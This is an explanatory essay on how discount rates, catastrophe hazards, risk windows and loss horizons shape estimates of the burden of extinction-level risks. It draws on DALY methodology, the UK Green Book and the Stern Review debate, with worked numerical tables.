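# Discount rates and time horizons in valuing catastrophic-risk reduction

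## How a future catastrophe becomes a present burden

The expected burden of a danger is the probability that it occurs multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause, or by the years of life that would be lost. Economists and health officials use it to compare very different dangers. A disease that is certain to kill 1,000 people next year has the same expected burden as an accident with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 100,000.

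The comparison is harder for an extinction-level event, meaning one that kills everyone, or so many that humanity does not recover. Survivors rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but the loss from an extinction-level event includes all the years in which people would otherwise have lived. The size of that loss depends on how much weight an analyst gives today to a distant year of life and on how many future years the analyst counts. Two analysts who agree on the probability of such an event can still produce estimates of its burden that differ by a factor of ten thousand, because one counts a century of lost life and the other counts a million years.

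### Where the count stops

Health statistics measure burden in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The Global Burden of Disease study, which began in 1991, developed the unit to put early death and disability on one scale (Bhutta 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). Its latest round covers 204 countries and territories (Hay, Ong and colleagues 2025, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*). *Burden dynamics of pulmonary arterial hypertension in China and the G20 aggregate* sets out the method. For each death, the study counts the standard remaining life expectancy at that age, and for illness it multiplies the number of people affected by a severity weight. A person who dies with 50 years of standard life expectancy left therefore adds 50 DALYs, and ten people who spend a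 year with a condition weighted at 0.2 add two.

A yearly DALY total of this kind has two separate time limits. It includes only deaths within one calendar year, and for each death it counts the years lost from the rest of that person's life. An estimate of catastrophic risk needs the same two limits, though they are usually far longer. The risk window is the period in which a catastrophe must occur to be counted. The loss horizon is how long after the catastrophe lost years are still counted. The two are easy to confuse because both are spans of future time, and a phrase such as "the risk over the next century" specifies only the window.

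A hypothetical island has one million people, and births balance deaths, so every year adds a million life-years. Seen from today, each of the next hundred years has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, for a total of 10%. Without the catastrophe, the population would have lasted another thousand years. The expected burden is then 10% of a million people times a thousand years, or 100 million life-years.

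If the analyst shortens the risk window from a hundred years to ten, the probability falls to 1% and the burden falls from 100 million life-years to 10 million. This excludes catastrophes after the first decade but still counts a thousand years of losses from each earlier one. If the analyst keeps the hundred-year window and shortens the loss horizon to 40 years, about what the average islander might have left to live, the burden falls to 4 million because descendants are no longer counted. Shortening both limits reduces it to 400,000.

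### Why later money counts for less

In the island example, a life-year counts the same whenever it falls within the limits. Most public appraisals instead apply a discount factor, which is the weight given today to one unit of benefit in a later year. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which future money or goods lose weight. If r is constant, the factor after t years is exp(−rt), or 1/(1+r)^t if discounting is applied in yearly steps.

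The UK government's appraisal manual, the Green Book, sets the discount rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, as Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study commissioned by the Treasury. At that rate, a benefit of £1,000 thirty years away is worth about £356 today (own arithmetic). Over longer periods, small differences in the rate have large effects on present value. Greaves (2017) notes in the preprint of *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of the debate, that a benefit a century away is worth more than 54 times as much at 2% as at 6%.

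Economists commonly build r from two parts, using the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare gets less weight only because it comes later. The other term, μg, accounts for changes in wealth, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and μ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

To derive the Ramsey rule, suppose consumption grows by a factor of exp(gt) over t years. With the usual welfare function, the benefit of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power μ. If μ is 1, for example, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from it. Growth therefore multiplies the benefit by exp(−μgt), and pure time preference multiplies it by exp(−δt). Together they multiply it by exp(−(δ + μg)t), so the discount rate is δ + μg.

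Greaves illustrates μ with a thought experiment from the economist Anthony Atkinson. A government can move money from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000, but some of it is lost in the transfer. Someone who would accept a loss of at most 60% is committed to a μ of 1. A limit of 40% implies a μ of about 0.55, and a limit of 80% implies about 1.74.

Britain currently uses 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ and 2% for g, so δ + μg is 2.5%. The Treasury adds one percentage point for catastrophic risk to reach 3.5%. The wealth term, μg, can also lower the discount rate. If people will be poorer in future, g is negative and an extra pound is worth more to them than to people now.

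### Why later lives may not

An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, but there is no obvious reason why an extra year of healthy life should. The Green Book therefore drops μg for health and applies a 1.5% discount rate to quality-adjusted life-years, which are related to DALYs but count healthy years gained.

The lower discount rate for health need not favour health over other benefits. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom show that the Treasury would get almost the same answer by using 3.5% throughout and raising the money value of a life-year by μg, or 2%, every year. For a life-year gained thirty years from now, the health rate gives a discount factor of 0.640, while the standard rate combined with the rising value gives 0.645. The gap comes from rounding in the yearly formula (own arithmetic). Gravelle and colleagues (2007) state more generally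 that the discount rate for health is roughly the rate for consumption minus the growth rate of the money value of health.

Holding the price of a life-year constant while applying the money rate is an error. The factor for the same life-year would then be 0.356, which removes almost half of the life-year's value for no stated reason. Studies risk this error when they convert lives into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people would pay £2,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, that value is £2 million. Richer people will presumably pay more, so the figure should grow with incomes.

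Few would defend the results of applying the money rate to lives over centuries. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, takes a rate of 5%, at which one life today is worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now.

Another reason to leave r aside when the loss is human extinction is that the Ramsey rule is a guide to small changes, such as a road or a flood barrier that makes future people slightly better off. Greaves points out that the rule's derivation assumes small changes, and that it is a poor tool for comparing futures that differ greatly. Extinction removes the whole stream of future welfare, so an analyst has to add up that welfare directly, and the wealth term then has no separate role.

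### The chance that the future does not arrive

Even without pure time preference, a distant life-year can carry less weight because humanity may have ended before then from some other cause. The Australian Treasury lecture accounts for this by multiplying each year's welfare by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Nobody knows when humanity will end, so a forecast has to use the probability that it still exists in a given year.

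The catastrophe hazard, h, is the yearly probability that humanity, or the society in question, comes to an end. It excludes ordinary deaths, since births replace the people who die. If h is constant, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−ht). Multiplying this by the factor for pure time preference, exp(−δt), gives the weight on a life-year t years away, exp(−(δ+h)t). A 1% hazard therefore lowers the weight by as much as a 1% rate of pure time preference.

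Now suppose that one life-year arrives every year from today until a horizon of H years. Its present weight is the sum of all those factors, and if the life-years arrive evenly through time the sum is

(1 − exp(−(δ+h)H)) / (δ+h)

When δ and h are both zero, every year counts in full and the present weight is H. Otherwise, the exponential term shrinks as H grows, and the present weight approaches 1/(δ+h) but never exceeds it, however long humanity lasts.

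**Present weight, in years, of one life-year every year up to horizon H (own arithmetic)**

| δ + h, per year | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 95.2 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 9.3 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 3% | 8.6 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

All the positive rates have been in official or near-official use. The Stern Review of climate economics used 0.1%, the British health rate is 1.5%, and the early burden-of-disease studies discounted DALYs at 3%, as Fleurbaey and Zuber note in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*.

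The choice of discount rate hardly matters over ten years, where the lowest entry is only 14% below the highest, but it determines nearly all of the value over a million years. A rate of 0.1% caps the value of the entire future at about 1,000 present years, and a rate of 3% caps it at about 33. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, their remaining lives, undiscounted, count for more than the whole human future discounted at 3%, even though that future includes their own lives.

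If the world population stays at eight billion, a 1% chance of immediate extinction has an expected burden of 80 trillion life-years, counted over a million years without discounting. Discounting reduces this to about 80 billion life-years at an annual rate of 0.1%, about 5.3 billion at 1.5% and about 2.7 billion at 3% (own arithmetic). A growing population would raise all of these figures, especially at low discount rates.

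The horizon and the rate also limit how much the other matters. At 3%, extending the count from a century to a million years adds less than two present years. Once H is several times longer than 1/(δ+h), the choice of where to stop has almost no effect on the total.

Discounting also applies to the risk window, because a catastrophe that strikes later removes years that already carry less weight. The island faces an equal chance of disaster in every year of the window, so the same formula applies twice, once to the window and once to the loss horizon. The product of the two results then replaces the product of the two undiscounted spans. With δ at 1.5% and no other hazard, the burdens change as follows.

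**Expected burden on the island, in life-years (own arithmetic)**

| Risk window | Loss horizon | Undiscounted | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 100 years | 1,000 years | 100 million | 3.45 million |
| 10 years | 1,000 years | 10 million | 0.62 million |
| 100 years | 40 years | 4 million | 1.56 million |
| 10 years | 40 years | 0.4 million | 0.28 million |

Without discounting, the short loss horizon divides the burden by 25, and the short window divides it by 10. At a 1.5% discount rate, the short window has the larger effect. It still divides the burden by more than five, while the short horizon divides it by little more than two because discounting has already removed most of the distant descendants from the total.

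### A value judgement and a fact

Pure time preference (δ) and the hazard (h) enter the formula in the same way, but people settle them differently. Pure time preference is a view about what matters. Setting δ at 0.1% means counting a life-year a thousand years away as about 37% of one today, even if it is certain to be lived. Evidence about what people value may inform this choice, but no observation could prove it wrong by itself. The hazard is a claim about what will happen, which Freeman and Groom call "a probability of existence".

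The cap of 1,000 years can therefore mean two things. If it comes from a hazard h of 0.1% per year, it is a forecast of how long humanity would survive on average at that level of danger, which is 1/h. If it comes from pure time preference, it reflects the analyst's choice to give later years less weight, so that even a million years of certain survival would count as a thousand.

A hazard rate also implies a chance of extinction, which others can compare with their own estimates. Freeman and Groom calculate that 0.1% a year means about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and that 1% a year means about 63%. The annual hazard implied by a forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the chance of survival, divided by the number of years. An even chance of surviving the century implies about 0.7% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction within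 a century, cited in the Australian Treasury lecture, implies about 0.18% a year and would cap the value of the future at about 550 times that of the present year (own arithmetic).

A hazard can respond to policy, unlike a value judgement. In *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, Tsur and Zemel (2009) studied an economy under threat of abrupt climate change. The hazard raises the discount rate, but emissions policy alters the hazard, so the rate depends on policy. Freeman and Groom accept a constant hazard rate h as a shortcut for a small background danger that policy cannot change. Where policy does change the danger, or the danger varies over time, they want analysts to model it directly, because a fixed rate would miss how a safer future raises the value of every later year.

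For the same reason, h should exclude the catastrophe whose burden the analyst is measuring. That catastrophe already enters the sum through its own probability. If the discount rate includes it too, a more dangerous catastrophe will make the future it threatens seem less valuable.

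## Disease burden: how the DALY treats future years

The Global Burden of Disease study counts lost years only within one human lifespan. It discounted future years at 3% a year until the 2010 round and has not discounted them since. Dropping the discount rate gave some diseases more weight and others less, but it had a much smaller effect than it would in valuing a million-year future.

### One lifetime per death

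The standard life expectancy used for each death comes from a reference table. In *Quantifying the burden of disease*, Murray (1994) set out the technical basis of the DALY and chose the model life table West Level 26, which gives a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for girls and 80 for boys.

Burden-of-disease studies use one "ideal" life expectancy for all countries and groups, and ignore every personal characteristic except age and sex, as the World Health Organization explained in *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*. A girl who dies at birth therefore adds 82.5 years of lost life to the total, whether people in her country usually die at 60 or at 85. If the studies used local life tables, her death would count for less in a poorer country, because other dangers there shorten lives.

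Researchers have since updated the table, but *The State of Health in Jordan, 1990–2023* reports that they still use it the same way in the latest round.

The DALY now counts losses from illness over a shorter period than losses from death. Earlier rounds of the study counted new cases and included the future years of illness from each, so a person who went blind in 2001 added several decades of blindness to the 2001 total. The study now counts everyone living with a condition during the year, and later years of the same illness count toward those years' totals.

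### The original weights

Murray's DALY discounted later years at 3% a year. For a death with L years of standard life remaining, and leaving age aside, the count is

(1 − exp(−rL)) / r

This is the formula for present weight from the previous section, with the person's remaining years as the horizon. In the DALY literature, r is the discount rate, applied here to health rather than money. For a death with 60 years remaining, a 3% rate gives a count of (1 − exp(−0.03 × 60))/0.03 = (1 − 0.165)/0.03, or about 27.8 years. Without discounting, the count is 60 years. Greaves points out in *Discounting future health* that at 5% it falls to 19.

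**Life-years counted for one death (own arithmetic)**

| Standard years remaining | 0% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 80 | 55.1 | 30.3 |
| 60 | 60 | 45.1 | 27.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 33.0 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.1 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

A 3% discount rate removes more than 60% of the years lost when a newborn dies, but only 14% of the years lost when someone with ten years left dies. Discounting therefore reduces the weight of the newborn's death from eight times that of the older person's to three and a half times.

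The original DALY also gave different weights to years lived at different ages, on the ground that children and old people depend on adults. The weight at age x was 0.1658 × x × exp(−0.04x). It peaked at 1.52 at age 25 and stayed above 1 from about age 8 to age 54, according to a sensitivity analysis in *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (2006), a volume on the 2001 round that Alan Lopez and colleagues edited. The weight was 0.68 at age 5 and 0.71 at age 70 (own arithmetic). Murray and Lopez chose the constant 0.1658 so that the weights would not change the global total.

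Age weighting made a year of childhood count for less, but it made a child's death count for more than it did under discounting alone, because the child also lost the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. In Murray's full formula, which *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* sets out with its standard constants, the death of a newborn with 80 years ahead counts as 33.0 lost years, and that of a 20-year-old with 60 years ahead as 35.0 (own arithmetic). One critic objected that the DALY valued these two lives about equally when the empirical data suggested a fourfold difference. Others rejected age weights on principle because they wanted every year of life to count the same. Murray and Acharya replied in 1997 that the weights treat people fairly because everyone can expect to pass through every age.

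They defended the 3% figure less strongly, calling it "entirely arbitrary" in a passage quoted by Fleurbaey and Zuber. It was a compromise, the lowest rate acceptable to economists who wanted health discounted like money and the highest acceptable to people who wanted only enough discounting to spare the present generation an excessive sacrifice. A US expert panel on cost-effectiveness had also recommended 3% in 1996, for both costs and health.

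### Eradication and postponement

The worry about sacrifice came from a thought experiment about eradicating a disease, which Murray and Acharya considered the only strong argument for discounting health. Suppose people lose a million life-years to a disease every year, and a research programme has a small chance of eliminating it. If humanity never ends and future life-years aren't discounted, the expected gain is infinite, and the programme beats any treatment for people who are ill now. At a 3% discount rate, eliminating the disease is worth about 33 million life-years today, so the programme no longer automatically beats other uses of the money.

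Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that health budgets are rarely all-or-nothing. If a ministry moves one dollar from eradication to treatment, it will usually delay eradication slightly rather than prevent it. The ministry should therefore compare the patients whom slightly earlier eradication would spare with the patients whom the dollar could treat today, and both numbers are finite. They also note that the gain must be finite on a planet with a finite life. This is less reassuring, because a finite gain can still be very large. If the disease would otherwise persist for a million years, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of eradication is worth a billion life-years undiscounted (own arithmetic).

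Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, argued that analysts should discount health and money at the same rate. Suppose £1,000 buys one life-year today but could instead earn 3% a year. After 24 years it will have roughly doubled and, if treatment still costs the same, will buy two life-years. An analyst who does not discount health should therefore prefer to wait. But the same reasoning applies after 24 years, and again after 48, so nobody ever receives treatment. If the analyst also discounts health at 3%, two life-years in 24 years are worth about one today, and waiting no longer has an advantage.

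The argument, if sound, would count against any gap between the discount rates for health and money, including Britain's rates of 1.5% for health and 3.5% for money. Greaves objects that the invested money would buy less health than the argument assumes. A richer society should be willing to pay more for each year of healthy life, so a treatment worth funding today will easily qualify for funding later. Future patients would get that treatment anyway, and the invested money would pay for something less cost-effective.

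Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that if analysts discount money at 3% and health at 1%, the money value of a life-year must be rising by about 2% a year. Postponing a programme therefore raises the money value of its benefits, but the 3% discount eventually outweighs this increase, so the best delay is finite. A programme whose benefits today just equal its costs should start in about 55 years, and one worth three times its cost should start at once (own arithmetic).

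At a discount rate of exactly zero, however, the calculation favours delay at every date. Fleurbaey and Zuber doubt that a sensible government would keep delaying for ever, since each delay would leave people now alive in worse health than their successors and strengthen their claim to help. The discount rate on health should then rise, and they consider it a serious drawback that a rate fixed at zero cannot. They prefer a low positive rate based on how fast lives are lengthening, because they give somewhat less weight to an extra year for people who already live longer. World life expectancy rose from 34 years in 1913 to 70 in 2012, or about 0.7% a year, and they expect slower growth in future.

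### How the study dropped both weights

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the consequences of both discounting and age-weighting unacceptable. They saw no reason why the time a person loses to illness or death should depend on when the illness occurs, or on when someone does the calculation. Their one exception was uncertainty about whether future generations will exist, which they thought would justify only a very small discount rate.

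The chance that a catastrophe would have killed the same person anyway is the only uncertainty that reduces the years lost after a death, and it has little effect over a single lifetime. With a catastrophe hazard of 0.1% a year, the death of someone with 60 years left to live still counts as 58.2 lost years (own arithmetic). Greaves accepts other kinds of uncertainty, such as the chance that a hospital closes or that doctors find a better treatment, as reasons to discount future health benefits. But they give no reason to go on discounting after the date of a death, since no later discovery will bring the person back.

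Anand and Hanson also accused the DALY's supporters of confusing measuring disease with allocating money. This objection is a good answer to both puzzles about waiting, because they concern when to spend and on whom. A count of the healthy life people lost last year does not determine when a ministry should build a clinic. The count also stays finite at any discount rate, because each person's remaining life is finite.

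DALY studies dropped discounting and age weights at different times. The original study of 1990 used both. For 2001, *The Burden of Disease and Mortality by Condition*, by Mathers, Lopez and Murray, kept the 3% discount rate but left out the age weights, as a project on disease priorities in developing countries had chosen to do. The WHO kept the age weights in its own results for 2000 to 2002. Its update for 2004 again used both in the standard DALY, but also offered a "no frills" version with neither.

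The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, published in *The Lancet* in 2012, dropped both discounting and age weighting. Murray and his co-authors now held that a year of healthy life matters equally whenever someone lives it. They acknowledged the eradication paradox but no longer wanted to use discounting to solve it. They argued that governments should openly weigh fairness and other concerns alongside the DALY total. The WHO made the same change in its own estimates soon afterwards. Fleurbaey and Zuber have doubts about a zero rate, but they call the change from 3% to zero "probably a good move" for this purpose. They suggest also publishing a variant at about 1%.

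### Which diseases gain and lose

The sensitivity analysis in *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* recalculated the 2001 burden with and without discounting. Removing the discount increased the burden from early deaths the most, so the share due to disability fell from at least 36% to just over a quarter. Malaria, measles, whooping cough, meningitis and conditions around birth accounted for a larger share of the undiscounted burden, and cancers and cardiovascular disease for a smaller share.

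Few causes moved far in the rankings, because diseases differ so much in how many people they kill or disable that a change of weights seldom reverses their order. The analysts judged that gaps in the underlying health data mattered far more than the choice of discount rate. The formula also limits the rate's effect, since raising it from 0% to 3% reduces the DALY count for a death with 80 years remaining by a factor of 2.6, and the count for an older person's death by less. A change of rate can reverse the order of two diseases only if it outweighs the difference in their death tolls.

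Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, tuberculosis about 1.2 million and cancer about 10 million, out of some 60 million deaths from all causes. Death and illness from all causes together account for somewhat under three billion DALYs a year. Malaria kills mostly young children and cancer mostly older people, so a rough calculation of the effect of discounting can use an average number of years of life lost per death for each disease.

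**Rough yearly loss from deaths alone, in life-years (own arithmetic)**

| Cause | Deaths a year | Assumed years lost per death | 0% | 3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malaria | 0.6 million | 75 | 45 million | 18 million |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | 40 | 48 million | 28 million |
| Cancer | 10 million | 25 | 250 million | 176 million |

Without discounting, malaria and tuberculosis impose almost equal burdens, and small changes in the assumed averages could put either one ahead. At a 3% discount rate, the burden of tuberculosis is over 50% larger than that of malaria. Cancer has by far the largest burden with or without discounting.

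### Deaths that have not happened

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) attributes past deaths to their causes. A danger that has never killed anyone adds nothing to this count, however likely it is. COVID-19 added nothing to the burden of 2018, although a new pandemic was already possible, and it became a leading cause of death in 2020.

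A measure of expected burden would count the risk of an event before it happened. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of eight million deaths a year, not far below that of cancer. The yearly statistics would record no deaths from it until it happened, but that would not be evidence that the danger is small. The study does not need to include such an event, because its purpose is to measure health that people have actually lost.

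The measure also leaves out people who are never born. When a child dies, it counts the remaining years of that child's life but not the lives of any children she might have had. If everyone died in a single year, with 40 years left on average, the loss under DALY rules would be 320 billion life-years undiscounted and about 186 billion at 3%, so removing the discount raises the total by about 70%. Counting a thousand years of human life instead, as in the island example, would multiply the undiscounted total by 25 (own arithmetic).

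## The Stern Review: discounting welfare only for the chance of extinction

Disease statistics stay finite without discounting, but climate damage has no natural end. The British government commissioned the economist Nicholas Stern to study the economics of climate change, which meant weighing harms that would last for centuries. The Stern Review, published in 2006, gave welfare the same weight whenever people enjoy it, apart from a discount of 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity might no longer exist.

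The Stern Review writes this 0.1% as δ, and most later authors call it a rate of pure time preference. But the Review uses it to account for the chance of extinction, which makes it a catastrophe hazard. In effect, the Review sets δ to zero and h to 0.1%.

### A chance of survival in place of impatience

In chapter 2 and its appendix, the Stern Review argues that a future generation has the same moral claim as the present one, provided that it exists. The Review therefore discounts future welfare only for the chance that an outside shock, such as a meteorite strike, could end humanity before a policy's benefits arrive. It assumes a constant yearly hazard, h, so the weight on welfare t years from now is the probability that humanity survives until then, exp(−ht).

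A table in the appendix converts candidate rates into chances of survival over ten and a hundred years. The same formula works for longer periods.

**Chance that humanity still exists at a constant yearly hazard (own arithmetic)**

| Hazard | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 0.7% | practically nil |
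| 1.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1 in 22,000 | practically nil |
| 1.5% | 86.1% | 22.3% | 1 in 3.3 million | practically nil |

Stern's team ruled out the higher rates because they implied implausibly high chances of extinction. A hazard of 1.5% a year would mean a 14% chance within a decade and 78% within a century. Even 0.1% looked high to them, since humanity would have been very unlikely to last this long at that rate. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and at 0.1% a year its chance of surviving even 10,000 years would have been 1 in 22,000. Past survival is weaker evidence about dangers people have recently created, such as nuclear weapons.

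The figure has little other support. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey for their 2026 review thought it "sort of pulled out of thin air". The risk it implies is also substantial, with an expected yearly death toll not far below that of cancer. Stern's team assumed that climate policy could not change this risk, so they never asked what reducing it would be worth. They also held it constant forever, although humanity would be much more likely to survive into the distant future if the risk fell over time.

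### How much the rate drove the climate results

The Review's best-known result was a loss from climate change equal to at least 5% of consumption "now and forever". To get it, Stern's team ran a model called PAGE a thousand times, with different assumptions about warming and damage, and followed each run to 2200. They averaged the discounted welfare across the runs, then found the starting level of consumption per person that would give the same welfare if it grew at 1.3% a year with certainty. They did the same for a world without climate damage. The percentage gap between the two starting levels is the loss. The 5% is therefore the steady loss that would be as bad as the uneven one in the model, most of which comes late, and not an estimate of how much poorer people were in 2006.

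Yohe (2006), in *Some thoughts on the damage estimates presented in the Stern Review*, repeated the calculation at higher rates. He used straight-line approximations to the Review's published damage paths, so his figures at 0.1% are somewhat lower than the Review's.

**Average loss from climate change, as a percentage of consumption per person**

| Effects included | Review, 0.1% | Yohe, 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
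|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Market losses and abrupt change | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The same, with stronger warming | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Also harm to health and nature | 14.4 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Raising the rate from 0.1% to 3% removes about nine-tenths of the loss in every row. Most of that loss is in the far future. With all effects included, damage after 2200 makes up 55% of Yohe's total at 0.1%, 19% at 1% and only 1% at 3%. He probably overstates the drop a little, because the Review team estimates a 6.7% loss at 1%, compared with his 3.7%. Even on their figure, a rate of 1% removes more than half of the 14.4% loss.

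The Stern Review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world output. That is far less than a loss of 14.4% and roughly equal to a loss of 1.1%. Yohe warned against comparing the figures directly, since the cost estimate stops around 2050 and the proposed cuts would prevent only part of the damage. He also thought the case for acting soon was undeniable whatever the discount rate, because the risks at each level of warming were reason enough.

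A rate of 3% is too high to defend as an annual extinction risk, because it would imply a 95% chance of extinction within a century (own arithmetic). Anyone who prefers the right-hand column therefore has to hold that future welfare matters less.

### Separating δ from μ

Yohe changed only δ and left μ at 1, but Stern's critics objected to the Review's values for both. One of them, Martin Weitzman of Harvard, guessed in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that most economists would accept "a trio of twos": 2% for δ, 2 for μ and 2% for growth. With these values, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 6%, compared with 1.4% for Stern's values of 0.1%, 1 and 1.3%. At 6%, damage a century away has one-hundredth of the present value that it has at 1.4%.

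Changing Stern's values one at a time shows where that factor of a hundred comes from.

**Present value of £1,000 of damage a century away (own arithmetic)**

| Change to Stern's values | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.4% | £247 |
| δ raised to 2% | 3.3% | £37 |
| μ raised to 2 | 2.7% | £67 |
| Growth raised to 2% | 2.1% | £122 |
| μ and growth both raised | 4.1% | £17 |
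| All three raised | 6.0% | £2.50 |

The two rates differ by 4.6 percentage points, of which δ accounts for 1.9 and the wealth term for 2.7. So most of the disagreement was about how rich future people will be and how much an extra pound is worth to richer people.

Weitzman also reduced the Review to a single choice, whether to pay 1% of GDP now to prevent a loss of 5% of GDP a century from now. Growth makes the loss bigger in pounds, but it also makes the people who bear it richer. When μ is 1 these two effects cancel exactly, so only the δ of 0.1% shrinks the benefit, and each pound spent returns about £4.50. With the trio of twos it returns about 10p. Raising either δ or μ is enough to reverse the recommendation, since the return would fall to 68p with δ alone raised to 2%, and to 61p with μ raised to 2, growth at 2% and δ left at 0.1% (own arithmetic).

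A critic could therefore reject the Review's conclusion without discounting future welfare. Weitzman notes that a δ of zero and a μ of 3 also produce a discount rate of 6%. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Greaves counts among the supporters of equal treatment across time, similarly concluded that μ should be higher.

William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is a standard tool of climate economics, started from market returns. If capital earns 5% and growth is 2%, a μ of 2 leaves 1% for δ, a μ of 2.5 leaves nothing, and a μ of 1.5 leaves 2%. Market data can at best determine the total, so splitting it between δ and the growth term still takes judgement. Freeman and Groom add that a δ found by subtraction also includes any errors about growth, risk and taxes, and that asset prices may give too little weight to the interests of people not yet born. They cite a calculation by Frikk Nesje, who assumes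 that people care about other families' descendants as well as their own. If that concern is 10% to 20% stronger than saving behaviour suggests, the right discount rate is 20% to 40% lower than the one Nordhaus's method gives.

Replying to critics, Stern's team accepted that reasonable people can differ on the ethics, but wrote that this "does not mean any old assumption will do" (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007). In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) still held that many critics had misapplied standard discounting, partly by overlooking problems with market information and partly by paying too little attention to how large the damage could be.

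Weitzman rejected the Review's formal analysis but came close to agreeing with it about the damage. He thought climate spending was best understood as insurance against a small chance of ruin. If growth might turn sharply negative, a discount rate based on the assumption that our descendants will be richer leaves out the cases that matter most.

The wealth term has no separate role when the loss is human extinction, so only the argument about δ carries over from the Stern debate. Someone who accepts a δ of zero and a μ of 3 discounts climate damage at 6% a year but still counts a life in 2500 as fully as one today, apart from the chance that humanity is extinct by then.

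### Arguments for a zero rate

Frank Ramsey, who devised the rule in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". All three were condemning the practice more than arguing against it. Their underlying idea is impartiality, which Greaves illustrates with headaches. If two people have equally bad headaches and their circumstances are alike, the year in which each one suffers is no reason to care more about curing one than the other.

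Tyler Cowen gave a more formal argument from the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In Greaves's version, Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and the timing makes no difference to anyone else, so the Pareto principle favours the later life. A planner with a δ of 1% gives the later life only 37% of the weight of the earlier one, and so prefers the earlier life unless the later one is at least 2.7 times as good (own arithmetic).

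The same problem arises when a patient must choose when to have an operation. This example avoids an objection that a defender of discounting might make to the previous case, that it is far-fetched because a child conceived a century later would be a different child. Suppose the patient can have the operation now or in ten years, and would gain 5% more healthy life by waiting. If she cares only about her total healthy life, she should wait, but a planner who discounts her welfare at 1% a year will want her to have it now.

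Discounting is also awkward when the rate is applied to the past, because earlier people then count for more than people now. Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister whose lecture on extinction supplied the earlier example of lives at 5%, points out that at that rate Christopher Columbus's life is worth more than the lives of everyone alive today. Columbus died in 1506, and 520 years at 5% multiply the weight of a life by about 100 billion (own arithmetic). At the values that economists propose for δ, the result is odd but hardly absurd, since Columbus counts as about 13 people at 0.5% and fewer than two at 0.1%.

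If a planner discounts future welfare but not past welfare, the planner's judgements change with the date. Suppose a government in 2026 can give up one unit of welfare so that people in 2126 gain two. With a δ of 1%, those two units count as only 0.74 units today, so the government refuses. In 2126 its successor, giving past and present welfare equal weight, will judge the refusal a mistake, and the first government could have predicted this. Greaves considers such foreseeable regret less serious than a plan that later governments would try to reverse, since by 2126 the refusal can no longer be undone.

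Antony Millner (2020) argues from doubt about the ethics itself. In his model, planners disagree about δ, but each accepts that their view might change. They come to agree about the distant future, and their δ for it tends towards zero if they treat a zero rate as a serious possibility. A simple average illustrates the idea, though it is much cruder than his model (own arithmetic). Someone who gives 0% and 2% equal credence gives a life-year a century away an average weight of 0.57, equivalent to discounting at about 0.57%. A thousand years away, the 2% view contributes almost nothing, so the average weight is 0.5 and the equivalent rate is 0.07%. The argument does not apply to a planner who is certain that δ should be at least 0.5%.

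### Arguments for a positive rate

Kenneth Arrow found impartiality appealing but denied that morality fully requires it. Most people think parents may favour their own children, and Arrow thought a generation may similarly favour itself. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, call the Review's discussion "unbalanced" because it ignores such agent-relative ethics, in which a person's duties depend partly on their ties to others. They trace the tradition to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world.

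Cowen and Derek Parfit answered that how valuable future welfare is and how much people must sacrifice for it are separate questions. A father can believe that his daughter's happiness is worth the same as a stranger's and still think he is free to favour her when he buys a present. On this view, the analyst should count future welfare at full value and state openly how much the present generation may keep for itself.

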